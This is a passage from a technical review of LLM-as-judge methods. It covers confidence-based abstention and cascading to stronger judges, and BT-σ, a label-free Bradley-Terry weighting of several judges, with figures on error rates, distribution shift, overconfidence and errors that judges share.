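The bound holds for the error rate averaged over many draws of labelled and new pairs, so a single draw can exceed it. For a specialised judge on MT-Bench, the error rate averaged 0.098 across splits, with a standard deviation of 0.023. If the rates are normally distributed, almost half of the splits exceeded 0.10.

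The guarantee also assumes that new cases come from the same source as the labelled ones. When Badshah and colleagues set the cutoff on RewardBench, which is easier, and applied it to the other two benchmarks, the error rate rose to between 0.149 and 0.203. When they set it on the harder benchmarks and applied it to RewardBench, the error rate stayed below 0.07, but the system rejected many verdicts it could have accepted. Wrong labels also led it to accept fewer verdicts. With 10% of the labels flipped, the share accepted from Qwen2.5 32B on MT-Bench fell from 51% to 5%.

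Abstaining leaves gaps in a ranking. A Bradley-Terry model can be fitted without every pair, but if the judge abstains on A against B and prefers each to C with 0.95 confidence, A and B tie. The bound on errors applies to individual verdicts, not to the ranking a system builds from them.

Instead of abstaining, a system can pass doubtful pairs to a stronger judge. Li and colleagues accepted Jev's verdict if its average confidence over both orders was at least 0.9 and otherwise asked GPT-6. On 1,610 new pairs, this sent 31.5% to GPT-6, including 85% of the pairs Jev had got wrong. The combination was right on 93.4% of pairs and cost 41% as much as using GPT-6 alone, which was right on 92.5%. It doesn't catch Jev's confident errors, which were more common when the worse answer was more elaborately written. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, Jev's error rate was 7.9% on those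 pairs and 1.5% on pairs where the better answer was more elaborately written.

### Inferring reliability without labels

SCOPE needs labelled pairs. Qian and colleagues try to find out which of several judges to trust from the comparisons alone. Their method, BT-σ, adds to the Bradley-Terry model a number $\sigma_k$ for each judge $k$:

$$P_k(i\succ j)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(s_i-s_j)/\sigma_k}}$$

The system fits one set of strengths for all judges, together with the $\sigma_k$. A small $\sigma_k$ means judge $k$'s probabilities respond strongly to differences in strength. If every judge compares every pair, the resulting order is the same as sorting by a weighted sum of the judges' probabilities, where judge $k$ has weight $1/\sigma_k$.

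Eight open models with up to 9 billion parameters compared pairs of summaries, dialogue replies and search passages, each pair in both orders. The table gives the rank correlation with human judgments.

| Method | Summaries | Dialogue replies | Passages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average of eight judges | 0.452 | 0.546 | 0.436 |
| Bradley-Terry, eight judges | 0.494 | 0.585 | 0.453 |
| BT-σ, eight judges | 0.505 | 0.599 | 0.469 |
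| Bradley-Terry, Gemma 2 9B alone | 0.504 | 0.594 | 0.453 |

Bradley-Terry's gain over the plain average more likely comes from averaging the two answer orders than from its single consistent ranking, the explanation Qian and colleagues give. The paper describes this step for the Bradley-Terry methods but not for the plain average, and with every pair compared, both methods should produce the same ranking from the same probabilities.

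BT-σ adds 0.011 to 0.016 to this. The passage result uses only 7 of 21 queries, because the researchers left out those on which the judges' rankings had almost no correlation with the human labels. Gemma 2 9B alone does almost as well as all eight judges on summaries and replies, and it reaches 0.637 on replies when only its winners are used, without its probabilities. However, identifying Gemma as the judge to use requires labels.

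Better judges tended to receive higher learned weights. The rank correlation between the weights and the judges' individual performance was 0.86 on summaries and 0.60 on replies. The weights correlated even more strongly with self-consistency, measured by the absence of cycles, at 0.95 and 0.90.

Some of those cycles are order effects. The average cycle rate was 0.44 when judges compared how engaging the replies were. But with six replies and one winner per pair, at most 8 of the 20 possible triples can be cycles, a rate of 0.40. The measure must therefore also count cases in which a judge prefers A to B in one order and B to A in the other.

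BT-σ can rate a judge as more reliable because it is overconfident. Suppose two judges both rank A above B and B above C. One reports 0.95 for every comparison, and the other reports 0.60 for A over B and B over C, and 0.69 for A over C. The fit gives the first judge 5.7 times the weight of the second, although they agree on every winner.

It also cannot detect judges that share the same error. Suppose two judges prefer the longer answer every time, a third correctly ranks the answers in the opposite order, and all three report probabilities of 0.95. Each judge's comparisons are consistent with one another. The best fit matches the two judges that agree and gives the third zero weight, because its probabilities conflict with the shared strengths. Qian and colleagues acknowledge that a consistent but biased majority cannot be distinguished from a correct one without labels.

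Two judges can get the same pairs wrong often enough to matter. On the 350 JudgeBench pairs, Li and colleagues counted 75 errors by Jev and 24 by GPT-6. Both judges were wrong on 15 pairs, compared with about five expected if they erred independently.
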